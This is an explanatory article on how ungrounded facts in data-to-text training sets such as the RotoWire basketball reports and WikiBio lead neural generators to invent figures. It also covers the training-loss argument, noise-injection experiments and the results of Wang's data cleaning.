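# How ungrounded facts in training data teach text generators to invent numbers, and what cleaning the data changes

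## What is an ungrounded fact, and how common is it in training data?

Data-to-text generation is the automatic writing of prose from structured input such as a table, a database record or a list of attributes. Typical products are weather forecasts, sports reports and short biographies. Early systems used hand-written rules and templates. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have mostly trained neural networks on examples that pair an input with a text a person wrote on the same subject. The network learns to reproduce this human-written text, called the reference text, and researchers usually also score the network's output against it. Many reference texts state facts, often figures, that the paired input does not contain, and a system trained on them learns to invent figures.

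### The Rockets–Nuggets game

Wang (2020), in *Revisiting Challenges in Data-to-Text Generation with Fact Grounding*, pairs the statistics of one professional basketball game with a sports journalist's report on it. The table lists the Houston Rockets with 18 wins, 5 losses and 108 points, and the Denver Nuggets with 10 wins, 13 losses and 96 points. Dwight Howard's row lists 26 points, 13 rebounds and 30 minutes of play, and James Harden's lists 24 points, 10 rebounds and 10 assists. Researchers treat each cell as a record made up of an entity (Dwight Howard), a value (26) and a type (points).

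The journalist began with the two teams' standings and the final score, which are in the table. The journalist then added facts that are not in the table, which covers only a single evening. Houston had won two games in a row and six of its last seven. Howard was back after missing 11 games with a knee injury and was supposed to play only 24 minutes. Denver had lost four of its last five, and the teams would meet again on Wednesday.

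A grounded fact is a statement that a reader can take straight from the input or derive from it, such as Denver's 38 percent shooting. An ungrounded fact is a statement in the reference text that the paired input does not support, though it may well be true. theScore's *NBA Game Summary*, a separate account of the same game, also says Howard missed 11 games and Houston won six of seven, and NBC Sports' *Dwight Howard drops 26 and 13 in return* confirms the 11 games. The journalist made no mistake, and the figures are ungrounded only relative to the table that researchers later paired with the report.

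Wang also prints a sentence that a trained system produced for this game. In it, the Rockets trail by eight points at halftime, outscore the Nuggets 59–42 in the third quarter and win "on the road". According to theScore, Houston led 54–48 at halftime, won the third quarter by one point and was playing at home. The invented figures also don't fit the real final score, because a team that wins 108–96 after outscoring its opponent 59–42 since the break must have been down by five at halftime.

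This is called hallucination, meaning generated content that the input contradicts or does not support. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) calls the contradicted kind intrinsic and the unsupported kind extrinsic. The halftime claim is intrinsic because the tables in this corpus include each team's points per quarter, as a sample input in *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (2023) shows. The survey's basketball example of the extrinsic kind is the journalist's own sentence about six wins in seven. It was good reporting by the journalist, but a system with only the table would have been guessing, even though the claim was correct.

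Faithfulness is the degree to which a generated text states only what its input supports. Ji and colleagues distinguish it from factuality, which they measure against world knowledge, so a text can be unfaithful and still correct. They add that tolerance for hallucination is very low in data-to-text work because faithful output is essential there.

### How a system learns from the pairs

Most of the systems researchers first tried on these data were encoder-decoders, which are neural networks with two parts. *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation* (Wiseman, Shieber and Rush, 2017) describes a typical one. The encoder converts each record into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the record's entity, value and type. The decoder writes the text one word at a time. At each step, it weighs the records, takes in the words so far, and assigns a probability to every word that could come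 next.

During training the decoder does not write freely. The training program feeds it the reference text up to some point and checks how much probability it gave to the word that the journalist actually wrote next. The penalty for a whole text is

loss = − Σ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, s)

where yₜ is the reference's word at position t and s is the set of records. A word to which the decoder gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a word at 0.05 adds about 3. The program then adjusts the network's weights to make the loss smaller, and does this over thousands of texts.

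The training loss counts every word in the same way. It treats the 26 in Howard's 26 points and the six in Houston's six wins out of seven alike, although the table supports only the 26. Lebret, Grangier and Auli (2016) trained an earlier network on the same kind of loss and acknowledged in *Neural Text Generation from Structured Data with Application to the Biography Domain* that it penalized a wrong nationality or occupation no more than a wrong "a" or "the".

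Names and numbers give such a network trouble, because many of them are rare and some are missing from its vocabulary altogether. A copy mechanism gives the decoder a second way to produce a word, which is to take the value of a record and put it into the text. In the version that did best for Wiseman and colleagues, the conditional copy model, the probability of a word is

p(word) = p(copy) × p(word | copy) + p(generate) × p(word | generate)

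The network estimates whether the next word is a copy at all. If it is, the records compete with one another to supply it; if not, the word comes from the ordinary vocabulary. (In the alternative, the joint copy model, records and vocabulary words compete in one pool.)

To train the switch, Wiseman and colleagues had to know which words in a reference were copied, but the journalists hadn't labeled them. They counted a word as copied when it matched the value of a record whose entity appeared in the same sentence. This rule works for Howard's 26 points, but it would also count the 11 in his 11 missed games as copied, because the tables list shots attempted and, according to NBC Sports, he scored those points on 11 shots. The network would then learn to fetch a number of shots where the sentence needs a number of games. A figure that matches nothing in the table has to come from the ordinary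 vocabulary, where nothing ties it to the input.

### What the audits found

The basketball corpus, RotoWire, contains about 4,900 professionally written reports that Wiseman and colleagues took from the website of the same name. The site's readers play fantasy basketball, in which people pick imaginary teams and score points based on real players' statistics. The average report has 337 words, and the average table has 628 records. Wiseman and colleagues chose the task partly because they expected reports of this kind to be mainly about what is in the data. They also collected about 10,900 fan-written reports from another site, SB Nation. On these, the best system scored only 1.78 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with the reference text, presumably because many of the fans wrote about things outside the tables.

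Wang found that about 40% of the content of RotoWire's reports does not map directly to any record, although the dataset had looked far cleaner. For numbers alone, the share is lower, at roughly a quarter. Wang wrote rules that match figures in a report to cells in the table, with an estimated precision of 98% and recall of 95%. The rules found a record for 72% of the numerical words, and for 74% after Wang added more team statistics to the tables.

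To see what the unsupported material consists of, Wang picked 30 reports at random and sorted their ungrounded sentences by hand.

| Type | What the sentence is about | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | Earlier games: recent form, career highs, averages | 69 | 43.9% |
| Schedule | Coming games and opponents | 33 | 21.0% |
| Events during the game | For instance a winning shot with one second left | 23 | 14.7% |
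| Inference | Judgements from the statistics, such as one player carrying the team | 23 | 14.7% |
| Aggregation | Figures combined across players, such as two stars' joint score | 9 | 5.7% |

That makes 157 cases, a little over five per report. Reports in Wang's enlarged version of the corpus average 14 sentences, so the hand count agrees well with the 40% estimate. But thirty reports is a small sample, so the smaller shares in the table could easily shift by a few points in another sample.

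Whether the last two rows, aggregation and inference, count as ungrounded depends on the definition. Wang's 40% includes whatever fails to match a record directly, but a wider definition of a grounded fact includes what a reader can derive. Anyone with the data table can add up two players' points, and a judgement that one player carried his team may rest on figures that are all there. The two categories make up about a fifth of the cases, so excluding them would lower the ungrounded share of the reports to roughly a third, which is still large. History would then account for more than half of the remaining cases. It contains most of the ungrounded numbers, such as winning streaks, games missed and averages over the last four games. Wang describes the schedule and in-game material as largely non-numerical.

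Some ungrounded facts appear in the most routine sentences of basketball reports. Thomson, Zhao and Sripada (2020), in *Studying the Impact of Filling Information Gaps on the Output Quality*, used a parser to group RotoWire sentences that differ only in names and numbers. The most common opening gives the teams, their standings, the score and the day, as in "beat the Washington Wizards (31-19) 105-96 on Wednesday". They counted 26 sentences of exactly that form in the training reports and more than 800 close variants. The original data include neither the day of the week nor the stadium, which many of the variants also name.

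Sentences about the next game are so standard in game reports that Wiseman and colleagues built one into the simple template system they used for comparison. It ended each report by saying that one team would next play the Dallas Mavericks at home and the other would play the Bulls away, regardless of which teams had just played. *Map&Make* (2025), which uses the same corpus for the reverse task of building tables from reports, lists recent trends, upcoming fixtures and players' streaks among the content that goes beyond the match. When the researchers corrected the data for that task, they kept only statistics from the match itself.

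Lebret and colleagues built WikiBio, the other much-studied corpus, from 728,321 biographies in the English Wikipedia. They paired each article's infobox, the small fact table at the side of the page, with the article's first sentence. On average, that sentence has 26 words and punctuation marks, of which fewer than 10 also occur in the infobox. This is only a crude sign of a mismatch, since words like "was" and "the" rarely appear in tables.

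Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019), in *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*, asked crowd workers whether each sentence mentioned only information that a reader could infer from its infobox. Three workers judged each pair independently, and the majority decided. They passed 38% of the sentences, and the other 62% contained something extra. One example is Michael Dahlquist, whose infobox gives his dates, his birthplace and his occupation as a drummer. The reference sentence adds that he played in the Seattle band Silkworm, which is correct but can't be inferred from the infobox.

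The 62% figure is less certain than it looks. Agreement among the workers was 0.30, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and Dhingra and colleagues found that the workers sometimes disagreed about what can reasonably be inferred from a table. However, a second result from the same study also suggests that ungrounded facts are common in the human references. Other workers compared pairs of texts for the same infobox and were told to penalize any information from outside it, even if it was true. They rated the best neural system above the human references, at 0.40 against 0.20 on the preference scale.

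The 62% figure for WikiBio and the 40% figure for RotoWire can't be used to rank the two corpora, because the first counts whole sentences with at least one extra fact and the second is a share of content. An average RotoWire report has five ungrounded sentences, so nearly every report would probably fail the test that Dhingra and colleagues applied.

### Where the mismatch comes from

WikiBio contains ungrounded facts because it automatically pairs infoboxes with the first sentences of Wikipedia articles. Editors did not write those sentences to describe the infoboxes, and different people may edit the two at different times. Lebret and colleagues found that the article on the English linguist Frederick Parker-Rhodes gave his birth date as March 1914, but his infobox listed November. The infobox also did not state his occupation directly, and one version of their model wrongly described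 him as an Australian rules footballer.

Texts that people write specifically for a dataset can also contain ungrounded facts. *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation* (Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser, 2019) reports that up to 40% of the examples were faulty in a set of restaurant descriptions that crowd workers wrote from lists of attributes. Some workers left details out, and some added their own. The paper also cites a corpus of paraphrases in which only 61% of the texts contained all the intended facts and no others. *An Extensive Evaluation of Factual Consistency in Large Language Models* (2024) gives an example from the restaurant set, in which a worker called a place reasonably priced although the input gave no price.

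RotoWire's journalists, by contrast, went beyond the table because they knew more than it contains. They followed the league, had seen earlier games, and wrote for readers who wanted to know who was injured and who was in form. They also differed from one another. *Learning to Select, Track, and Generate for Data-to-Text* (2019) identifies 32 writers in a rebuilt version of the corpus, one of whom wrote 607 of its roughly 3,700 reports, and notes that the original has two reports for some games. For those games, a network receives the same table twice, with a different target text each time.

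A larger table would close part of the gap. Thomson, Reiter and Sripada (2020), in *SportSett:Basketball*, built a database that adds stadiums and makes earlier and later games easy to look up, but they consider it highly impractical to supply everything a human writer might mention. To support a phrase about recent form, such as "three of his last five games", the table would need a separate entry for every combination of player, statistic, threshold and stretch of games that a journalist might pick. In the other paper, Thomson and colleagues judge the number of combinations unmanageable even for stretches of no more than five to ten games.

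## Why does a model trained on such text learn to invent numbers?

A network trained on RotoWire often encounters figures, such as Houston's six wins in seven, that it cannot predict from the table. The training loss still penalizes it for giving those figures a low probability. The network can reduce this penalty only by learning which figures usually appear in such sentences, and it then produces similar figures when it generates text.

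### What the training loss rewards

Take one position in a report where the journalist wrote a figure v. Let s be the table and w the words so far. Let q(v | s, w) be how often journalists write v in that situation, and p(v | s, w) the probability that the network gives it. The average loss at such positions is

average loss = − Σ q(v | s, w) log p(v | s, w)

where the sum runs over all the figures that could appear. Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, use a standard identity that splits this loss into two parts:

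average loss = KL(q ‖ p) + entropy(q)

The entropy measures how unpredictable the journalists' figures are, and training can't change it. The first term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the network's distribution is from the journalists'. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. The network with the lowest possible loss therefore reproduces the journalists' distribution exactly.

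Now suppose that the figure has nothing to do with the table once the preceding words are known:

q(v | s, w) = q(v | w)

When a figure in the report is missing from the table, the best possible network gives each candidate figure the probability it has after the preceding words in reports on any game. It therefore writes a plausible figure that is unrelated to the game in the table. *Controlled Hallucinations* (Filippova, 2020) illustrates this with birth months. A network without the table spreads its probability over all twelve months, while a network whose table lists the month puts its probability on that one. If the table does not list the month, the second network also spreads its probability over all twelve.

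This result follows mathematically for any architecture, assuming enough training data and a flexible enough network. A better network or a longer training run would only bring the output, including the invented figures, closer to the journalists' distribution.

Unsupported words should therefore also carry a loss that training can't remove. Kang and Hashimoto looked for this in Gigaword, a dataset of news articles and their headlines. In one pair, the text reports that Microsoft is unveiling a new operating system, and the headline adds that businesses can get it on Thursday. Kang and Hashimoto sorted 300 headlines by hand and found that 35% needed facts that were not in the text. The average loss was 34.3 on those headlines and 20.5 on the rest. Among headlines with a loss above 40, more than 80% needed new facts.

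However, *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation* (2024) reports only a marginal difference in loss between clean and noisy examples for BART, a pretrained network, on summarization and text simplification. This is probably because one unsupported word adds little to the total loss for a long text. The result doesn't contradict the derivation, which concerns single words, but it does mean that a high loss on a whole text is an unreliable sign of invented content.

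### An invented example: "won n of their last 7"

The following numbers are made up. Suppose that a network has begun a sentence of the form "won n of their last 7", and that journalists fill in n with these frequencies:

| n | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

If nothing in the table bears on n, the best possible network learns exactly this row. What it writes then depends on how the program picks a word from the probabilities. If the program always takes the likeliest value, it writes 4 every time and is wrong in 70% of games. If it draws a value at random according to the probabilities, it is right only when the draw happens to match the true value, which has a probability of

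Σ p² = 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.0625 + 0.0225 = 0.225

so it is wrong in 77.5% of games. Even the correct sentences count as hallucinations.

Training also penalizes the network for putting nearly all the probability on one value. With the probabilities in the table, its average loss is 1.54. A network that gave 4 a probability of 0.96 and each of the others 0.01 would have an average loss of 3.24, because its loss would be high in the 70% of games where the journalist wrote something else.

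In real reports the independence is only approximate. The RotoWire table gives each team's wins and losses for the season, and a team that stands at 18–5 has probably won most of its recent games. A good network would learn this pattern and shift its probabilities towards 5 and 6 for Houston. Its guesses would be right more often and look more convincing, but the table still wouldn't determine the correct number.

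The network doesn't learn to leave the figure out either, because every training text that starts a sentence like this finishes it with a number. Many reports never mention recent form, so the network also learns how often to start such a sentence. However, it can't learn to start one only when the table contains the figure, because the table never does.

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested the same reasoning on Llama 2, a large language model, in its version with 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on questions and answers, some of which were about things it had not learned in its earlier training. The text of those questions gave the model as little help with the answer as a basketball table gives with a winning streak. They predicted that the model would learn a "blind guess", a single distribution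 that fits the answers to all the unfamiliar questions and ignores which question is asked.

In one multiple-choice experiment, the correct answers to unfamiliar training questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. As new questions became less familiar, the model's answers to them approached the same even spread. When the researchers changed the training set so that the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C, the model's answers to unfamiliar new questions moved towards that split. On familiar questions, it still favored the correct letter.

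A second experiment, with short trivia questions, shows that a model can learn to withhold an answer if its training targets do. One version of the model trained only on correct answers, and it gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. Another trained with "I don't know" as the target for unfamiliar questions, and it increasingly wrote "I don't know" instead. A third had the same number of "I don't know" targets, but the researchers assigned them to questions at random. Its rate of "I don't know" did not vary with familiarity, so the benefit came from matching those targets to the right questions, not from their number. In these experiments the standard for a correct answer is world knowledge rather than an input table, but the training loss is the same, and the results closely match the derivation.

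### Can unsupported figures spoil the supported ones?

So far the derivation explains invented streaks and schedules. It does not explain why a network would get Dwight Howard's 26 points wrong, since that figure is in the table. Wang suggests that the ungrounded facts interfere with the network as it learns "when and where to copy". The copy formula from the last section, with g for the probability of a copy, shows how this could happen:

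p(v) = g · p_copy(v) + (1 − g) · p_generate(v)

If v is not in the table, p_copy(v) is zero, and the loss at that position is

−log(1 − g) − log p_generate(v)

The first term shrinks as g falls, so every figure of this kind pushes g down, while figures that the network can copy push it up. If the network could not tell the two situations apart, the best value of g would be the share of figures that it can copy. For the numbers in RotoWire, that share is about 0.72 by Wang's count.

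Suppose the copy part gives Howard's 26, a supported figure, a probability of 0.95 and the ordinary vocabulary gives it 0.05 (again invented numbers). The network then gives 26 a total probability of 0.93 when g is 0.98, but only 0.70 when g is 0.72. A program that draws words at random according to these probabilities would get the figure wrong 30% of the time instead of 7%.

A program that always picks the most likely word would still write 26 in both cases. If the most likely wrong figure had a probability of 0.3 in the ordinary vocabulary, g would have to fall to about 0.2 before the program chose that figure instead. A real network can also tell many of the situations apart. For example, g can be low after "of their last", which rarely precedes a figure from the table, and high after "finished with", which usually does. The damage should be greatest where the wording is similar, as in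 "is averaging 26 points" and "scored 26 points".

Numbers that match the table by accident, as Howard's 11 missed games match his 11 shots, may do more harm because they corrupt p_copy itself. Always choosing the most likely word does not protect against this.

The derivation shows that unsupported figures lower g, but not that they lower it enough to cause errors in figures from the table. Wang conjectured that they do, to explain why networks copied more accurately after training on cleaned reports, but did not measure g or test this explanation separately from the other effects of cleaning.

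Recent models also make mistakes when the prompt gives them enough to find the right answer, and noisy targets need not be the cause. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) described pairs of similar scientists and added one fact that ruled out one of the pair. For example, a prompt might say that a physicist did not formulate special relativity, which excludes Albert Einstein and leaves Enrico Fermi. Across 2,925 questions and eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, the error rate ranged from 2.5% to 37%. Many of the errors remained even when the model correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts. Hu and colleagues attribute them to associations that are very frequent in the training text, such as the one between Einstein and relativity. Errors in figures that the input supports are therefore, on their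 own, weak evidence that ungrounded targets caused them.

### Adding noise to translation data

Researchers can test the causal claim directly by adding unsupported targets to a clean dataset and training again. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, did this with about 160,000 pairs of German and English sentences. They trained one network on the original pairs and four others on the same pairs plus 21,000 mismatched ones (about 12% of the enlarged data), in which the translation was unrelated to the source.

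The four added sets differed in what they repeated. In the first, every source and every translation was different. The second paired each of 21 translations with 1,000 different sources, and the third paired each of 21 sources with 1,000 different translations. The fourth repeated 21 fixed pairs. The researchers then had each network translate 21 test sentences and identified the hallucinations by hand. The table below shows the number of hallucinations and the BLEU score on the ordinary test set for German to English.

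| Added pairs | Hallucinations, German to English | Hallucinations, English to German | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 21 | 0 of 21 | 33.65 |
| All different | 7 of 21 | 3 of 21 | 33.75 |
| Repeated translations | 9 of 21 | 2 of 21 | 33.26 |
| Repeated sources | 16 of 21 | 10 of 21 | 34.03 |
| Repeated pairs | Reproduced all the wrong translations | Reproduced all the wrong translations | 33.89 |

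The kind of hallucination depended on the kind of noise. When the network trained with repeated translations hallucinated from German, eight of its nine hallucinations were exact copies of a training target, although it had never seen the test sentences. Given a German sentence about an unpleasant situation that the speaker hopes to avoid in future, it wrote about a football player who had never experienced such a victory. For the network trained with repeated sources, the counts in the table cover only hallucinations that loop. Given the same sentence, that network wrote that "the us" and "the world" had "been in the past".

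The repeated-source condition matches the derivation most closely, because when one sentence is paired with 1,000 unrelated translations, nothing in the source can predict the target. This is an extreme version of a sports table with several possible streaks.

The BLEU scores hardly changed, and three of the four networks trained on noisy data scored slightly above the clean one. The ordinary test sentences resembled the clean part of the training data, while the mismatched material came from a different corpus. Most of the damage seems to have been limited to sentences like those paired with wrong translations. That fits the derivation, in which the best prediction depends on the input, and suggests that noise in one kind of sentence need not harm output for other kinds.

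This is good evidence that mismatched targets can cause hallucination, because the added pairs were the only deliberate difference between the networks. But the counts come from only 21 sentences. Seven or nine against none is hard to attribute to chance, but two or three against none could well be. The noise was also much cruder than in RotoWire, where a report usually matches its table and only adds to it.

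Raunak and colleagues also found that errors can multiply when one network's output becomes another's training data. They had their networks translate the sources of the original training set, then checked the results with an automatic detector. It flagged 41 pairs in the original data, 120 in the clean network's output and 688 in the output of the network trained with repeated translations. The other three noisy networks had counts between 119 and 136, close to the clean network's. So generating data with any of the networks increased the errors, but only one noise pattern made the increase much larger.

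### Do models hallucinate more than their data?

A network that fitted its data perfectly and drew its words from the learned distribution would make unsupported statements as often as the people who wrote the data. Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, found higher rates in several dialogue systems than in the data. They used three datasets in which one person talks to another about a topic with a short passage of background text at hand. Two linguists judged 200 replies from each source and counted a reply as hallucinated if the passage did not fully support it, even if it was true.

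| Dataset | Human replies | GPT2 | DoHA | CTRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 62.0% | 81.2% | 68.5% | 36.0% |
| CMU-DoG | 66.5% | 81.5% | 72.5% | 67.0% |
| TopicalChat | 63.9% | 79.0% | 78.0% | 65.2% |

The researchers fine-tuned GPT2, a general language model, on each dataset. DoHA has separate attention mechanisms for the passage and the conversation, and CTRL is GPT2 with extra input codes that steer it towards supported and less personal replies.

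Each percentage is based on 200 replies, so a difference of less than about nine points could easily be chance. The increase is therefore clear only for GPT2 on all three datasets and for DoHA on TopicalChat. The human baseline is also uncertain. Crowd workers judged 4,000 human replies from Wizard of Wikipedia and labeled 74.4% of them hallucinated, which is higher than DoHA's rate on that dataset. CTRL hallucinated far less than the humans there, but 42% of its replies were supported by the source passage yet unhelpful as conversation, often because they copied large parts of the passage.

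Most of the hallucinated human replies contained opinions, feelings and personal experiences, not figures. The study also included no network trained on clean dialogue, so it can't show by itself that the data caused the hallucinations. It adds to the translation experiment by suggesting that imitation is not the whole explanation, since GPT2's hallucination rate was 15 to 19 points higher than that of the people it learned from.

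Dziri and colleagues suggest several causes for the excess but test none of them. One is exposure bias. In training, the network always continues text that a person wrote, but in use it continues its own words, so one mistake can lead to the next. In the basketball example, a system that has invented an eight-point deficit at halftime must also invent a comeback to reach the final score. Other possible causes are habits from pretraining on internet text and the method of picking words. Dziri and colleagues drew words at random from only the most likely ones, so words appear in different proportions from those the network learned.

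### Does noise in the data set a minimum rate of hallucination?

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, state that it does. Their bound is

expected hallucination rate ≥ η · (1 − O(√(d/n)))

where η is the share of training examples with wrong labels or factual errors, d is the capacity of the model and n is the number of examples. As n grows, the part in brackets approaches 1 and the minimum approaches η. Mohsin and colleagues put the share of false claims in common web data at 2–3%, which would mean that no amount of such data could bring hallucination below 2–3%. They give no proof alongside the bound, and whether it is true depends on what the noise is like.

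For the simplest kind of noise it is false. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, surveys what is known for tasks with two possible labels. In random classification noise, each label has the same chance η, below one half, of being flipped. A rule whose true error rate is e then disagrees with the noisy labels at a rate of

η + (1 − 2η) · e

When 3% of the labels are wrong (η = 3%), a perfect rule disagrees with 3% of them, and a rule with a true error rate of 10% disagrees with 12.4%. The perfect rule still matches the labels more often, so with enough examples a learner can find it and make almost no true errors, even though it will still disagree with at least 3% of the labels.

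A minimum error rate does exist if an adversary can replace whole examples, inputs as well as labels. Diochnos gives a classic proof that no learner can then guarantee an error rate below ε if at least ε/(1 + ε) of the examples are corrupted. The adversary picks a rare input on which two candidate rules disagree and shows it with the wrong label as often as it appears with the right one, so the learner sees the same data whichever rule is true. With 3% corruption, no learner can guarantee an error rate below about 3.1%. This is close to the bound of Mohsin and colleagues, but it is a worst case that requires deliberate corruption.

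Text generation differs from both settings because a network can write by drawing from its learned distribution. Suppose 97% of writers with a certain table correctly write 26 points and 3% write a wrong number by mistake. A system that draws at random repeats the mistake 3% of the time, while a system that always chooses the most likely figure never does. Choosing the most likely figure doesn't solve the problem for Houston's winning streak. The table doesn't determine the correct value, so it can't be inferred from what most similar reports say, and the most likely figure is still a guess.

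The bound also doesn't fit this problem, because its η is the share of false statements, and the journalists' ungrounded statements are mostly true. If every sentence in RotoWire were true, η would be zero and the bound would allow a system with no hallucinations, but a network trained on those sentences would still invent streaks.

Not every system has to invent facts at some minimum rate. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a program could answer a fixed set of questions from a database, say "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinate. Their lower bounds, like the newer ones in *Innovation* (2026), concern errors that arise even from correct training text, and apply to models whose probabilities match the frequencies in that text. Kalai and colleagues also mention errors copied from faulty data but don't analyze them formally.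 The share of ungrounded facts in the training texts therefore sets a minimum only for a system that imitates those texts, which is what the ordinary training loss rewards.

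## What happened when ungrounded sentences were removed from basketball reports?

To test directly whether ungrounded sentences cause errors, Wang deleted them from the RotoWire reports and trained the same systems again. In the results, presented in 2019, the text from all three systems agreed with the tables more often. But the main measure covered only the kinds of figures found in the tables, so the experiment did not directly count invented winning streaks.

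### How the cleaning works

Sports reporters usually finish with one player or team before they move on to the next. Wang's program relies on this habit to work out what each number refers to. It has three main steps:

1. The program splits the report into sentences and works out which player or team each one is about. It takes a singular pronoun such as "he" to mean the last player named, and "they" to mean the last team.
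2. It tries to match each number with a record. Rules about wording decide the type, so "Channing Frye furnished 12 points" leads to Frye's record for points. The table supports the number if that record's value is 12.
3. It groups consecutive sentences about the same player or team. If the table supports at least one number in the group, the program keeps the whole group, and otherwise it deletes it.

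Wang also corrected the text and expanded the tables. In the text, the program turns number words into numerals, corrects percentages that the journalist rounded differently from the table, and uses one name for each player and team. In the tables, it adds team figures calculated from the existing data, such as total shots, points scored by substitutes, and the difference in points for each quarter and half. A sentence saying that Houston led by six at halftime then has a matching record. These additions raised the number of record types from 39 to 61. The program then drops any report with fewer than five matched records.

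These are the matching rules from Wang's audit of RotoWire. They have an estimated precision of 98% and recall of 95%, and they match 74% of all numerical words once the extra team figures are in the tables. Wang reports 94% precision and 80% recall for an earlier extraction by Ratish Puduppully and colleagues, who built two of the systems in the test.

Wang then added about 2,600 games from 2017 to 2019 and called the result RotoWire-FG, for "fact grounding". It has about 7,500 reports. Cleaning cut their average length by 38%, from 334.3 words to 205.9. The average report went from 14.0 sentences to 8.6, a loss of 5.4, which is close to the roughly five ungrounded sentences per report that Wang had found by hand.

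Cleaning raised the number of matched facts per report from 27.2 to 28.5, and the extra team figures account for the increase. The cleaned reports have one matched fact for every 7 words, compared with one for every 12 in the uncleaned reports.

The third step lets some ungrounded numbers through. The program can only keep or delete whole sentences, so in the Rockets report it keeps the plan to limit Dwight Howard to 24 minutes, which is in the same sentence as his 26 points. The rule as Wang states it would also keep the previous sentence, about the 11 games Howard missed, because it is about the same player. Houston's six wins in seven games would probably stay too, because that sentence directly follows the one with the final score. The rule would delete two sentences about Denver at the end of the report, which mention only its four losses in five games and a coming run of four home games.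 Wang does not report how many ungrounded numbers were left after cleaning.

The rule also removes some harmless sentences. A correct remark without a number, such as a judgement that the statistics support, stays only if it belongs to a group with a supported number.

### Three systems before and after cleaning

Wang tested three systems. ED-CC is the encoder-decoder with conditional copying that Wiseman and colleagues introduced along with the corpus. NCP, short for Neural Content Planning, selects and orders records from the table, then writes from this plan alone. ENT, an entity memory network, is ED-CC with an added memory for each player and team, which it updates as it writes.

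For this comparison, Wang cleaned only the original training reports and left out the newer games. All other settings stayed the same, and the test set kept its original, uncleaned reports.

To score a system, an extractor reads its output and lists every fact it recognizes as an entity, a value and a type, the same form as the table's records. Relation generation precision, or RG precision, is the share of these facts that match the table:

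RG precision = extracted facts that match the table / all extracted facts

Suppose a system writes that Howard had 26 points and 12 rebounds in Houston's sixth win in seven games. The extractor finds two facts, his points and his rebounds. The points match the table, but the table lists 13 rebounds, so RG precision is 50%. The claim about Houston's wins fits no record type, so it isn't counted.

Other measures compare the system's facts with those in the journalist's report on the same game. Content selection precision is the share of the system's facts that the journalist also used. Content selection recall is the share of the journalist's facts that the system used, and F1 combines the two. Content ordering measures how closely the order of the system's facts matches the journalist's, and a score of 100 means the sequences are identical. The table below gives Wang's results on the test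 set.

| System | Training reports | Facts per report | RG precision | Selection precision | Selection recall | Selection F1 | Ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ED-CC | Original | 23.72 | 74.80 | 29.49 | 36.18 | 32.49 | 15.42 |
| ED-CC | Cleaned | 23.36 | 79.88 | 29.36 | 33.36 | 31.23 | 13.87 |
| NCP | Original | 34.28 | 87.47 | 34.18 | 51.22 | 41.00 | 18.58 |
| NCP | Cleaned | 33.51 | 91.46 | 33.96 | 49.14 | 40.16 | 18.16 |
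| ENT | Original | 21.53 | 91.87 | 42.61 | 38.31 | 40.34 | 19.50 |
| ENT | Cleaned | 30.66 | 93.09 | 32.40 | 41.69 | 36.46 | 16.44 |

RG precision rose by 5.1 points for ED-CC, 4.0 for NCP and 1.2 for ENT. Wang reports an average gain of 2.7 points, but averaging the figures in the paper's table gives 3.4 on the test set and 2.9 on the development set, a separate group of reports that Wang used to decide when to stop training.

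After cleaning, the share of extracted facts that were wrong fell by about a fifth for ED-CC, from 25.2% to 20.1%, and by about a third for NCP, from 12.5% to 8.5%. The average report contained 4.7 wrong facts instead of 6.0 for ED-CC, and 2.9 instead of 4.3 for NCP. ENT's share also fell, from 8.1% to 6.9%, but its reports contained nine more facts on average, so the average number of wrong facts per report rose from about 1.8 to 2.1.

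After training on the cleaned data, ED-CC and NCP wrote much shorter reports, which lowered their BLEU scores. The number of extracted facts hardly changed, so their accuracy did not improve because they gave fewer figures from the table. Much of the text that disappeared was therefore probably material that the extractor doesn't recognize, such as recent form and upcoming games. This suggests that invented claims of that kind became rarer, but Wang did not count them before and after cleaning.

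On the test set, selection precision, F1 and ordering scores fell for all three systems. Recall fell for ED-CC and NCP but rose for ENT. Wang describes the selection and ordering scores as "on-par", which is fair for ED-CC and NCP but not for ENT, whose selection precision fell by ten points. The largest drop for ED-CC and NCP was 2.8 points, in ED-CC's recall, and both systems' F1 scores rose slightly on the development set.

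### How firm are the gains?

Wang gives one score for each system and training set, so the table doesn't show how much the scores would vary if training were repeated. Thomson and colleagues later trained a newer basketball system ten times on the same data with different random starting values, and its RG precision varied by about two points around the average. If Wang's systems vary as much, ENT's gain of 1.2 points could easily be chance. The gains for ED-CC and NCP are harder to explain by chance because both are large.

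Wang may also have taken some of the scores for uncleaned data from other people's training runs. *Improving Encoder by Auxiliary Supervision Tasks for Table-to-Text Generation* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2021) lists the scores that earlier papers published for ED-CC and NCP, and the RG precision scores listed there match Wang's to two decimal places. When Li and colleagues retrained NCP on the original data, they got 86.96, slightly below the published 87.47, so retraining alone is unlikely to explain NCP's rise to 91.46.

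The comparison for ENT is less secure because there are two baseline figures for its RG precision. Li and colleagues give the published figure as 92.96, while Wang gives 91.87 after correcting an error in the scoring program. ENT reached 93.09 after cleaning, which would be an improvement of only 0.13 points over the published figure.

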